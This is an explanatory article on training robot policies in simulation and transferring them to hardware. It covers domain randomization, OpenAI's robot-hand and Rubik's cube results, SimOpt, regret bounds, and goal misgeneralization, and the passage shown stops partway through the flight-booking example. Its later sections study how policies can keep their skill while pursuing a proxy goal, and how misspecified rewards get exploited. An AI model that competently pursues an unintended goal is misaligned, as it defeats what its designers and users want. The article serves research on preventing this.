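# Sim-to-real transfer and goal misgeneralization in robot policies

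## Robot policies, simulators and two kinds of failure

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control software in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. The software is a *policy*, a learned function that turns the robot's observations, and sometimes an instruction, into actions. The observations may be joint angles, accelerations or camera images. The actions are often target positions for the joints, which the policy issues dozens of times a second. Nearly all modern research on robot walking uses sim-to-real transfer, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025).

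A policy that worked in the simulator can fail on the robot in two ways. It may become clumsy and drop what it should hold, a problem engineers have long experience with. It may also stay skilful but use its skill for the wrong goal. AI safety researchers study this second failure, which they call *goal misgeneralization* and first demonstrated in simulated games and mazes.

### Learning from reward and learning from examples

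In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. The designers write a reward function that assigns a number to each step of an attempt (an *episode*), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm is designed to increase the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a puck across a table using a very simple reward, which was 0 when the puck lay within a set distance of its target and −1 at every other step.

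Walking usually takes more guidance. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) rewarded humanoid robots for matching a commanded speed and turning rate and for every step without a fall, and penalized them for crossing their feet, leaning, or changing their motor commands abruptly. Their reward function has fewer than ten terms, while earlier ones often had more than twenty. Each term is a possibly mistaken guess about what good walking involves.

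The other common way to train a policy uses no reward. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and the policy learns to reproduce those actions. Formally, it learns $p(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, describe this "behavioral cloning" as a way to avoid both reward design and risky exploration, and they report that a small single-task model can perform well after training on as few as 50 recorded attempts. Larger models trained this way include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers can also combine the two methods by improving a VLA with reinforcement learning after it has learned from demonstrations.

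### Why developers train in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts. On hardware each attempt costs time, and some cost parts. Bao and colleagues put the requirement for a stable two-legged gait at tens of millions of interactions, which they translate into months of continuous operation, with wear, breakages and a person standing by to reset the robot. (At 50 commands a second the bare count comes to days or weeks, so falls, repairs and resets would have to account for the rest.)

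Simulators remove most of that burden. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's simulation software, reports over 900,000 simulated steps a second on a grasp-and-lift task, with eight graphics processors running 16,384 copies of the scene in parallel. At that rate, fifty million steps take about a minute. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, then ran them on physical humanoids. Developers can also simulate high-speed collisions and hardware faults that they could not safely repeat in a laboratory.

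Simulated practice can save human labor too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that collecting 200 demonstrations of a drawer-opening task on the physical robot took about two working days. Building the simulator, which four tasks shared, took about one working day, and some 11 hours of computation then ran unattended. A policy that combined this simulated practice with 20 physical demonstrations succeeded more often on the real robot than one that learned from all 200 without simulated practice.

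Simulation is not always necessary. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot from about $2,200 of parts, and it learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour of physical experience. Cadene and colleagues cite manipulation policies that reached near-perfect success after one to two hours of training on the robot, with people stepping in to correct it. But Lupu and colleagues designed their robot to survive clumsy exploration and to be easy to repair. Training a humanoid this way would be harder, because a fall from full height could damage it.

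### Where the simulator and the robot differ

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the physical robot. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) measure it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot. They distinguish this gap from the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. The distinction matters because a crude simulator can still produce a policy that transfers well, provided the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. However, the measure can be zero for a policy that behaves differently on the robot but has the same expected return.

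Contact physics is one large source of mismatch. When a finger presses on a cup, the materials deform and the surfaces stick, slip and separate. Simulators replace this with point contacts and idealized springs to run fast, so a grasp that held in simulation may fail on the robot. Friction is a problem even when the contact model is sound, because someone has to choose a value for it and real surfaces change with wear and moisture. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's motor commands are too weak to get the robot moving.

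Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but in a real motor the current takes time to build up, and the available torque drops with the battery's voltage. Bao and colleagues warn that training without the motor's lag encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. Simulators also typically add random noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, while a real depth camera errs more at some distances than at others and loses data along the edges of objects. Simple renderers leave out lens flare, odd lighting and distortion from fast motion, which is a problem for any policy that uses a camera.

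Simulators also leave things out. Simulated rooms tend to be tidy, with simplified shapes and rigid objects, and simulated people, if there are any, follow preset patterns. Simulated gears do not wear out. Even a safety mechanism can widen the gap between simulation and reality, if the physical robot has a virtual wall that stops its arm and the simulated one does not.

Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because it strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that works only because of a fault in the simulated physics. Peng and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train under a single model of the physics. Moving a policy from simulation to hardware is a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in the situations in which a policy operates. It adds to the ordinary shift from one kitchen or warehouse to the next.

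### Domain randomization

One response is to stop looking for the single correct simulator. In *domain randomization*, developers train the policy across many simulated worlds whose physics, sensing or appearance they draw at random. OpenAI used it for a robot hand, and it is now routine for walking robots. Muratore and colleagues state the objective as the expected return over a distribution of worlds:

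$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta, \xi)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{\xi}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, and training searches for the $\theta$ that makes $J(\theta)$ as large as possible.
- $\xi$ is the list of simulator parameters for one world, such as masses, friction coefficients, delays and colors.
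- $p(\xi)$ is the probability distribution from which the developers draw $\xi$.
- $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ over an episode of $T$ steps, with $t$ counting the steps; $p(\tau \mid \theta, \xi)$ is its probability when the policy $\theta$ acts in the world $\xi$.
- $r_{\xi}(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.
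- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over trajectories within a world and then over worlds.

The formula leaves $p(\xi)$ for the developers to choose. For a humanoid, *PRIOR* (2026) lists friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.5, a load that adds or removes up to 5 kilograms, and a center of mass that shifts by up to 15 centimeters. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters for their puck-pushing arm. They drew most of these at the start of each episode and varied only the sensor noise and the time between actions from step to step. Developers usually draw parameters once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues observe that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing every parameter at each step would create physically impossible situations, such as blocks that change size while stacked.

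Anything the developers leave out of $\xi$ stays the same in every world, however widely the parameters in $\xi$ vary. Because $J$ is an average, rare worlds have little effect on it. A policy that earns a return of 1 in 99 worlds out of 100 and 0 in the other scores 0.99.

### One robot, three failures

An invented example shows two different ways a robot can fail. A company trains a kitchen arm in simulation to put a mug on a tray. The reward is 1 if the mug ends up standing on the tray and 0 otherwise. The developers randomize the mug's weight, the friction, the lighting and the motor delay, but they do not think to move the tray, which is at the left end of the counter in every simulated kitchen.

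In the first physical kitchen, the mug is wet and more slippery than any in training. The robot's fingers close, but the mug slides out and breaks. This is a *capability failure*, in which the policy acts incompetently in a new situation.

In the next kitchen, the tray is at the right end of the counter. The arm grips the mug firmly, steers around a kettle, and sets the mug down on the counter at the left end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy stays competent but acts as if pursuing the wrong goal, even though its training signal was correct. Here, the reward function would have given the arm's behavior a reward of 0. "Mug at the left end" is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that required nearly the same behavior as the intended one throughout training. The kitchen with the tray on the right is a *distinguishing situation*, where the two goals lead to different behavior.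 The policy's *regret* there is 1, which is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would.

Now suppose the developers had written a different reward, given whenever an overhead camera shows the mug inside the outline of the tray. The arm learns to hold the mug above the tray and never lets go. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the training signal itself rewards unwanted behavior. The arm does the same thing in the simulator, where anyone who watches a recording can catch it. The misplaced mug is harder to catch because the arm performs perfectly in every simulated kitchen.

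Asking how the training signal would have scored the bad behavior separates flawed rewards from misgeneralized goals in many cases, but not all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together. Goal misgeneralization can also be hard to distinguish from capability failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy does well in training and badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its skills, performs some other identifiable task almost optimally, and is still able to do the intended task. If the kitchen arm could not reach the right end of the counter, their definition would make the misplaced mug a capability failure. They test ability by asking whether a little further tuning would be enough for the policy to do the task, and they describe this test as provisional.

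In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a distinguishing situation precisely. A situation distinguishes two goals if some policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended one. No amount of training in situations that don't distinguish the goals can discourage the proxy goal. They assume that the reward remains reliable in distinguishing situations, but acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in those same situations.

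Policies that learn from demonstrations can have a closely related fault, which is relying on *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a feature irrelevant to the task, such as camera angle, that a policy uses because it was correlated with the right action in training.

The two failures also need different remedies. More practice with slippery mugs would reduce breakages but would not correct the error with the tray, so the robot would deliver more mugs intact to the wrong end of the counter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that when a policy plans ahead, a better model of how the world responds to actions reduces incompetence, but if the policy's internal standard of success is biased, the better model also makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

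### What "goal" means here

Saying that the arm pursues the left end of the counter describes its behavior across many situations, without assuming anything about inner experience or intention. Shah and colleagues call behavior consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. They state that the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

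Saying that the arm has a goal could be wrong, because it may merely be replaying a memorized movement that always ended on the left. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare two explanations of a policy's trajectories: that the policy is optimizing some reward, or that it is a fixed rule with no such aim. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the policy earns little of the intended reward and its trajectories are more probable under the first explanation. To test the kitchen arm, one could start the mug in odd places, block the usual path and nudge the arm off course. If the mug still reached the left end every time, a goal would describe the behavior better than a memorized movement. Several goals might still fit, such as the left end, the end by the window or the end farthest from the stove. Langosco and colleagues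 found the same kind of ambiguity in the video game CoinRun.

### Four questions in dispute

The disagreements over physical robots concern four questions. The first is whether embodied agents, in simulation or in hardware, have pursued proxy goals, or whether the recorded cases are just clumsiness and faulty rewards. The second is whether domain randomization prevents the pursuit of proxy goals, given that it varies only what the developers put into $\xi$. The third is whether simulated scores predict physical ones. The most direct evidence comes from *paired trials*, in which experimenters run the same policy from matched starting conditions in the simulator and on the robot. The fourth is whether passing every test in simulation shows that a policy is safe to deploy physically, if no simulated kitchen had its tray on the right.

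## The view that varied simulation prepares a robot for reality

Nobody can measure every friction coefficient, cable delay and worn gear in a robot hand, but optimists about sim-to-real transfer think a policy can work without those measurements. If it practices in enough different simulated worlds, the physical world should lie among them or close to them, and the policy can treat it as one more. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) stated this as a hypothesis in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, suggesting that if the simulator varies enough, reality may appear to the model as "just another variation". Over the next two years, researchers at OpenAI extended the idea from camera images to the control of a five-fingered hand that could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and they measured on the physical robot how much the variation helped.

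### Random colors

Tobin and colleagues began by varying the simulation's appearance. They trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from one camera image. The training images came from a fast, crude renderer, with no attempt at realism. The researchers covered the table, floor, robot and objects with random flat colors, gradients and checkerboards, moved the lights and the camera, and scattered up to ten irrelevant objects around the target. Most of the networks started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, but networks that started from random weights did nearly as well when trained on enough simulated images.

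The network's average error was about 1.5 centimeters on 480 real webcam pictures of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot arm using the network's estimates and standard motion-planning software to pick up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

The researchers then removed parts of the variation. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without irrelevant objects in the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. The remaining variation did not make up for what was removed. Randomizing colors also kept the network from using color as a shortcut and forced it to rely on shape and size, so it could pick out a target that sat beside other objects of the same color.

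*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a later OpenAI paper, reports a starker difference between vision networks trained with and without randomization. The network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation to within 4 degrees on simulated images but was off by 129 degrees on real ones, about the same as random guessing. The randomized network's errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

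### Random physics

These networks only located objects. Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to the physics of their puck-pushing task, where errors in the simulator affect what each action does. They varied the mass of each arm segment from 0.25 to 4 times its default, the damping in each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and identical joint commands produced clearly different movements in simulation and on the robot. Their best policy still succeeded in 89% of 28 physical trials, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy trained in a single fixed simulation failed all 10 of its physical trials.

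That comparison slightly overstates the effect of randomization, because the best policy also had a memory and the failed one did not. A memoryless policy trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Randomization therefore raised the success rate from zero to about two thirds, and memory probably accounts for the rest of the improvement, though 12 trials are too few to establish the size of either effect.

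Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one parameter held fixed. Success dropped to 29% when the time between actions never varied and to 25% when the simulated sensors had no noise, but only to 64% when the masses of the arm segments stayed fixed. Varying the masses therefore mattered less than varying the timing or adding sensor noise. The researchers also tested the original policy with a packet of chips attached to the underside of the puck, which changed how the puck slid. The policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the packet.

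### OpenAI's robot hand

Turning an object in a robot hand's palm is a harder case because the fingers constantly make and break contact and one slip ends the attempt. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a five-fingered hand whose motors pull tendons to move its 24 joints. The policy had to rotate a block to a target orientation, and then it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or completed 50 rotations.

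Their simulator was a rough approximation. It applied torque directly to the joints instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The researchers calibrated what they could in the simulator, centered many of the random ranges on the calibrated values, and added crude versions of effects it lacked, such as slack in the tendons, tracking markers that briefly freeze, and small random pushes on the block.

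| Quantity | How it varied between simulated worlds |
|---|---|
| Object dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
| Masses of the object and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times the default |
| Motor force gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times the default |
| Action delay | each motor had an even chance of an 80-millisecond delay |
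| Camera position | up to 1.5 millimeters either way |

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the effect of the variation by training five policies and running each ten times on the physical hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during the tests. The policy trained with all the randomizations achieved a median of 13 consecutive rotations. Removing either the random physics or the added effects, such as tendon slack, lowered the median to 2, and removing all randomization lowered it to 0.

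This is strong evidence that randomization mattered, but also that it did not close the gap between simulation and reality. In simulation the fully randomized policy had a median of 50 rotations, while its ten physical trials ranged from 1 to 50. Because trials stopped at 50, the true difference may be larger than the measured one. Randomization also lengthened training: reaching the same simulated performance took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) in a single world and about 100 years (50 hours) across randomized ones.

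The skill carried over unevenly to other objects. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the hand reached a median of 5 rotations. The hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere. The researchers suggest this was because they had not randomized any parameters for rolling, or because rolling objects are more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand.

### How memory identifies a world

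A policy trained in thousands of simulated worlds can use memory to adapt to each one, instead of settling on a compromise that is mediocre in all of them. Most parameters stay fixed for a whole episode, so the first seconds of contact carry information about the rest of it. If a block moves sluggishly when the finger pushes it, it is probably heavy, and it will still be heavy ten seconds later.

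Peng and colleagues and the OpenAI hand team both used recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. The hidden state serves as a running summary of what has happened so far, and the policy uses it, along with the current observation and the goal, to choose an action. The policy isn't given the friction or the mass, but training favors hidden states that contain information about the current world because that information helps the policy earn reward.

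Andrychowicz and colleagues checked whether the hidden state held such information. After 5 seconds of simulated handling, they could tell from the hidden state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. On the physical hand, the policy with memory achieved its median of 13 rotations, while policies without memory achieved 3 to 3.5 and often got stuck until time ran out. The researchers ran these tests at different times, and repairs had altered the hand in between, so part of the difference may come from the hardware. In a simulator with no randomization, where there were no varying properties to infer, policies with and without memory learned equally well.

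Akkaya and colleagues examined the process more closely in 10,000 simulated trials, each requiring the hand to flip a Rubik's cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the hidden state partway through, the policy slowed on the next flip and then regained its speed. When they redrew the physics instead, the policy slowed and also dropped the cube more often, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the earlier physics. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then declined, but the policy never fully regained its earlier performance. The researchers could predict the cube's size from the hidden state with over 80% accuracy, but its mass with only 50 to 60%. They suggest that mass matters less to a policy that turns the cube slowly and deliberately.

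### Letting the ranges widen themselves

Someone still had to choose the ranges, and in 2018 that took months of adjustment, with repeated trips between the simulator and the robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this work with an algorithm they called automatic domain randomization. It runs as follows:

1. Each parameter starts with a range of zero width, fixed at the value calibrated from the real robot.
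2. Most of the training experience comes from worlds drawn at random from the current ranges.
3. With a set probability, the algorithm runs a test instead. It picks one parameter, sets it to the lower or upper end of its range, and draws the others as usual. This is *boundary sampling*.
4. The algorithm adds the policy's score, such as the number of targets it reached, to a list kept for that end of the range.
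5. When the list is long enough, the algorithm takes the average. If the average reaches the higher of two thresholds, that end of the range moves outward by a fixed step. If it falls to the lower threshold or below, the end moves inward. The algorithm then clears the list and continues.

The policy therefore trains in a harder set of worlds only once it can cope with the edges of the current set. In simulation, Akkaya and colleagues found that new policies took longer to learn when the fixed ranges were wider, while a policy trained on gradually growing ranges progressed much faster.

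They summarized the breadth of the ranges with an entropy score. If parameter $i$ ranges from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$ and there are $d$ parameters, the score is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

This is the average logarithm of the widths, in units called nats per dimension. Doubling every range adds about 0.69.

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, used a version of the algorithm on a robot hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. For each end of a range, the algorithm averaged the number of consecutive successes over up to 256 episodes, then widened the range if the average was above 20 and narrowed it if the average was below 5. The range for the multiplier on the block's friction grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60, and the maximum probability of a delayed action rose from 5% to 31%. Training their best models took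 8 graphics processors, whereas OpenAI had used 32 graphics processors and 400 servers.

Handa and colleagues also point out that the algorithm adjusts each range separately and doesn't model how the parameters interact, so it can't learn that very low friction is manageable with a light block but hopeless with a heavy one. It also can't detect that a parameter is missing, because it only adjusts the ranges of parameters that a person has already chosen, such as friction.

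### The Rubik's cube results

Akkaya and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Rubik's cube. A standard program computed the moves, and the policy had to carry them out with one hand. Each trial started with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble. Scrambling demands the same dexterity as solving, and a solved cube was easier to set up. The full sequence had 43 steps, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Completing at least 22 steps counted as half a scramble. Each policy had ten trials.

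| Training | Source of face angles | Entropy | Mean steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | at most −0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 0.47 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
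| Automatic, months (XXL) | Cameras only | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy's ranges were, on a geometric average, at least 2.8 times as wide as the hand-chosen ones. The policy was also surprisingly hard to disturb. It still completed several turns and flips in each test when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, or prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The researchers did not count successes in these tests.

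The table supports the optimistic view less firmly than it first appears to. Only the two policies trained for two weeks used the same amount of computing. Between those two, automatic randomization raised the mean from 1.8 steps to 3.8, but neither policy completed half a scramble in any trial. The same kind of matched comparison favored automatic randomization more clearly on the easier block task. The XL and XXL policies had months of extra practice on a larger scale, during which the researchers also improved the simulator and altered the network. Their entropy scores are almost identical, but one completed half a scramble in three of ten trials and the other in six of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The results show that a policy with very broad and very long simulated practice can sometimes perform a delicate physical task, but they don't separate the effect of breadth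 from the effect of practice.

The simulated training was also not enough by itself to replace sensors in the cube. The 60% and 20% figures depend on a cube with internal sensors that measured the angle of each face. When cameras supplied those angles instead, the hand finished half a scramble in two of ten trials and never finished a full one.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

An older approach to the sim-to-real gap is to measure the robot and correct the simulator. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) combined this approach with randomization in a method called SimOpt. The researchers objected that very wide randomization ranges include worlds where the task is impossible. In one of their tasks, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole, and wide ranges produced many worlds where the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too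 short to reach it.

SimOpt starts with modest ranges and repeats a loop. The developers train a policy in simulation and run it a few times on the robot. They then run the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds with different parameters and compare the recorded motions. The aim is to choose the parameter distribution $p_\phi$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[ D\left(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}}\right) \right]$$

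where $\tau_\xi$ is what the sensors would record in the simulated world $\xi$, $\tau_{\text{real}}$ is what they recorded on the robot, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. A limit on how much $p_\phi$ can change in one update keeps it from jumping to worlds in which the current policy has never practiced. The developers then train the policy in the corrected worlds and begin again.

Chebotar and colleagues ran the physical robot only three times per round. After two rounds, it put the peg in the hole in 18 of 20 trials. In a second task, it opened a cabinet drawer in all 20 trials after one round. The comparison used only joint angles and the tracked position of the peg or drawer handle, so the robot did not need to measure its own reward.

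The two approaches overlap. OpenAI's researchers centered their ranges on calibrated values, and SimOpt varies its simulations around its best estimate. SimOpt requires physical runs before the policy works, and a new rope would presumably require new ones. Broad randomization, by contrast, requires far more computing but no physical trials during training. Both depend on the same list of adjustable parameters; SimOpt could find better values for the rope's stiffness, for example, because someone had made it adjustable.

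### When theory predicts transfer

The hope that reality will be one more variation has a mathematical counterpart. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked how large the real-world regret of a policy trained only in simulation can be. (They call this regret the sim-to-real gap.)

They assume that the simulator can produce $M$ different worlds, that training draws each equally often, and that the real world is one of them, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return.

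The core of the proof starts from the assumption that some policy has regret of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ worlds. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average regret is also at most $C$, and its total regret across all the worlds is at most $MC$. Because regret is never negative, the trained policy's regret in any single world, including the real one, is also at most $MC$.

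It remains to find a policy with a small $C$. A good candidate spends its early steps finding out which world it is in and then acts in the best way for that world. This requires memory. Using policies that learn as they go, Chen and colleagues prove that over $H$ steps the trained policy's regret in the real world is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

Here $D$ (different from the $D$ in the SimOpt formula) is a bound on the average time needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. The regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the regret per step shrinks the longer the robot operates. The regret grows even more slowly if the worlds differ clearly enough from one another. In the worst case, a policy without memory can incur a constant amount of regret per step.

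Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the number of worlds is infinite. Chen and colleagues must then also assume that training has a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and that the policy's return changes smoothly between neighboring worlds. If this condition fails, the regret can grow in proportion to $H$, which leaves no useful guarantee.

The theorem explains why variation and memory work well together, but its conditions are hard for a robot hand to meet. A simulator with rigid fingertips and no screw holes does not include the real hand among its worlds, whatever friction it uses. A finite $D$ requires that the robot can recover from anything, but a hand that has dropped its block on the floor can't pick it up again. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition, too, the regret can grow in proportion to $H$. The bound also rises with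 $M$, so adding irrelevant worlds weakens the guarantee.

### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Transfer has since become much easier to attempt, as the 15-minute humanoid training of Seo and colleagues illustrates. For manipulation, *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) automates much of the work that OpenAI's engineers did. The system takes a written instruction and one photograph of a table. Language-model agents build a simulated copy of the scene, write a program that performs the task there using the exact location of every object, and record 1,000 successful demonstrations under random variation. A policy that receives only camera images and the robot's own state then learns to imitate the demonstrations.

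The system varies object positions, the table's size and height, lighting, backgrounds, cameras and control delays. It also disturbs the simulated robot mid-task, for instance by making it miss a grasp, and records how the program recovers.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on a two-armed robot across seven tasks, including grasping a brick, putting a screw in a basket and stacking bowls. They ran 40 physical trials for each policy on each task, 840 in all, whereas OpenAI managed only ten trials per policy. The best policy, a VLA pretrained on other data, succeeded in 74.6% of trials on average, ranging from 60% for the screw and basket to 92.5% for the brick. A policy trained from scratch on the simulated demonstrations averaged 66.8%, which better measures what simulation alone provided. The results also show that current policies still fail at simple tabletop tasks between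 a quarter and a third of the time.

In a further experiment, conducted in simulation, training with random backgrounds lowered a screw-grasping policy's success rate against a fixed background from 87.5% to 72.5%, but raised it from 0% to 70% against backgrounds unlike any in training. A developer who knew the robot would never leave one room would do better not to randomize the background.

The physical trials stayed close to what had been planned for. The developers placed objects according to the same rules in training and testing. When the task was to put a nut on a plate, the nut always started upright because the demonstration program had found no way to grasp it lying flat. Li and colleagues report that stacking small blocks, inserting screws, and longer tasks that move several objects in turn remain difficult.

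### How the policies fail on hardware

The OpenAI hand failed most often by dropping the block while its wrist tilted downward. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained another policy with that wrist joint locked, and the median number of rotations rose from 13 to 28.5. Some drops came in the first seconds of a trial, perhaps because the policy misjudged the block or the hand before it had enough experience of them. At other times the edge of the block caught in a screw hole. The simulated hand had no screw holes, so the policy's training never included freeing a block from one.

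The hand also broke, most often at the same wrist joint, which probably carried the heaviest load. Each repair changed the robot slightly, so the physical system that a policy has to match kept changing. This is an argument for training in many varied simulations rather than in one fitted precisely to the robot.

Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the robot hand seemed to drop the Rubik's cube more often after struggling with one face for a while. The policy relies on memory to adapt, and they suggest that its memory of how the cube behaves in a flip had faded after several seconds in which the cube barely moved.

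Ranges that are too wide cause a less obvious failure. Chebotar and colleagues trained simulated arms to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's position. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 centimeters, but at 10 centimeters it learned only to reach the handle. Most of the reward in that task came from reaching the handle, which explains the behavior better than the robot having a goal of its own. The researchers describe such policies as conservative.

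### What supplied goals leave untested

All of these failures were of skill or training. None of the researchers describes a robot that skilfully did something other than its intended task. Whether this is evidence that transfer preserves goals depends on how the robots got their goals.

In the OpenAI experiments, each policy received its goal as an input. Peng and colleagues gave their policy the target position for the puck. The hand's policy received the rotation still needed to bring the block to its target, and in the cube task a conventional program supplied each step as a goal. The reward used the same target, and the developers drew new targets throughout training. A policy that always pushed the puck to the center of the table would have received very little reward. Varying the target constantly produces distinguishing situations for any proxy goal tied to a fixed place. The kitchen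 arm that put its mug at the left end of the counter would probably not have learned this if its developers had given it the tray's coordinates and moved the tray between episodes.

Some of the physical behavior also fits the intended goal well. Akkaya and colleagues report that when the hand accidentally turned the wrong face of the cube, their best policies usually turned it back and resumed the original step, which a memorized sequence of movements would not do. Li and colleagues describe a trial in which a person moved a plastic cone just before the robot grasped it. The robot drew back the arm it had been using and picked up the cone with the other one. A robot that had learned only to close its gripper where the cone had been would have missed it.

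But the goal input meant "turn the block to match this orientation" in every simulated world and in the laboratory. Handa and colleagues note that OpenAI's targets always had one face of the block pointing straight up, a restriction they dropped in their own later experiments. With OpenAI's targets, a policy that matched the requested orientation would have behaved the same as one that turned the block to the face-up position nearest to it. The two would have behaved differently if the target had the block balanced on an edge. There is no particular reason to think the hand had learned the second rule, but a score of 13 rotations, or 50, can't rule it out.

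The scoring would have made such a case hard to notice anyway. The trials counted how many targets the hand reached before it dropped the object or ran out of time. If the hand had competently pursued some other orientation, the trial would have been recorded as a time-out, the same as if its fingers had jammed.

Memory does not solve this problem. In OpenAI's tests, the hidden state held information about size, mass, gravity and timing. Peng and colleagues kept the goal out of the part of their network that had memory, reasoning that the goal carried no information about the physics. Training gave these policies practice in inferring what kind of world they were in, but not what their designers wanted.

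The bound in Chen and colleagues' theorem likewise applies to a real environment only if it is among the $M$ simulated worlds. If every simulated kitchen has its tray on the left, the bound does not apply to a real kitchen with the tray on the right. If the simulated worlds include enough situations where a proxy goal earns less than the intended one, a policy that pursues the proxy goal has a lower average return, and ideal training will reject it. Minimax regret training is meant for cases where such situations are rare.

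## The view that a robot can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They can accept every result from the robot-hand experiments and still worry that a policy will keep its skill on the hardware but pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" for this failure. Langosco and colleagues had called it "objective robustness failure" but adopted the new name, and they ran the first experiments designed to produce it.

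### Why training can leave the goal open

The argument has four steps:

1. Several goals can fit the training behavior equally well, as "mug on the tray" and "mug at the left end" did for the kitchen arm.
2. Training scores only behavior. Two policies that act alike in every training situation earn the same reward, whatever they would do elsewhere.
3. Something other than the reward therefore decides which policy emerges. Shah and colleagues name the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and chance, such as the random numbers a network starts with.
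4. A later shift can separate the goals while leaving the skill intact.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the first step with an invented flight-booking assistant that contains no neural network. The assistant scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight:

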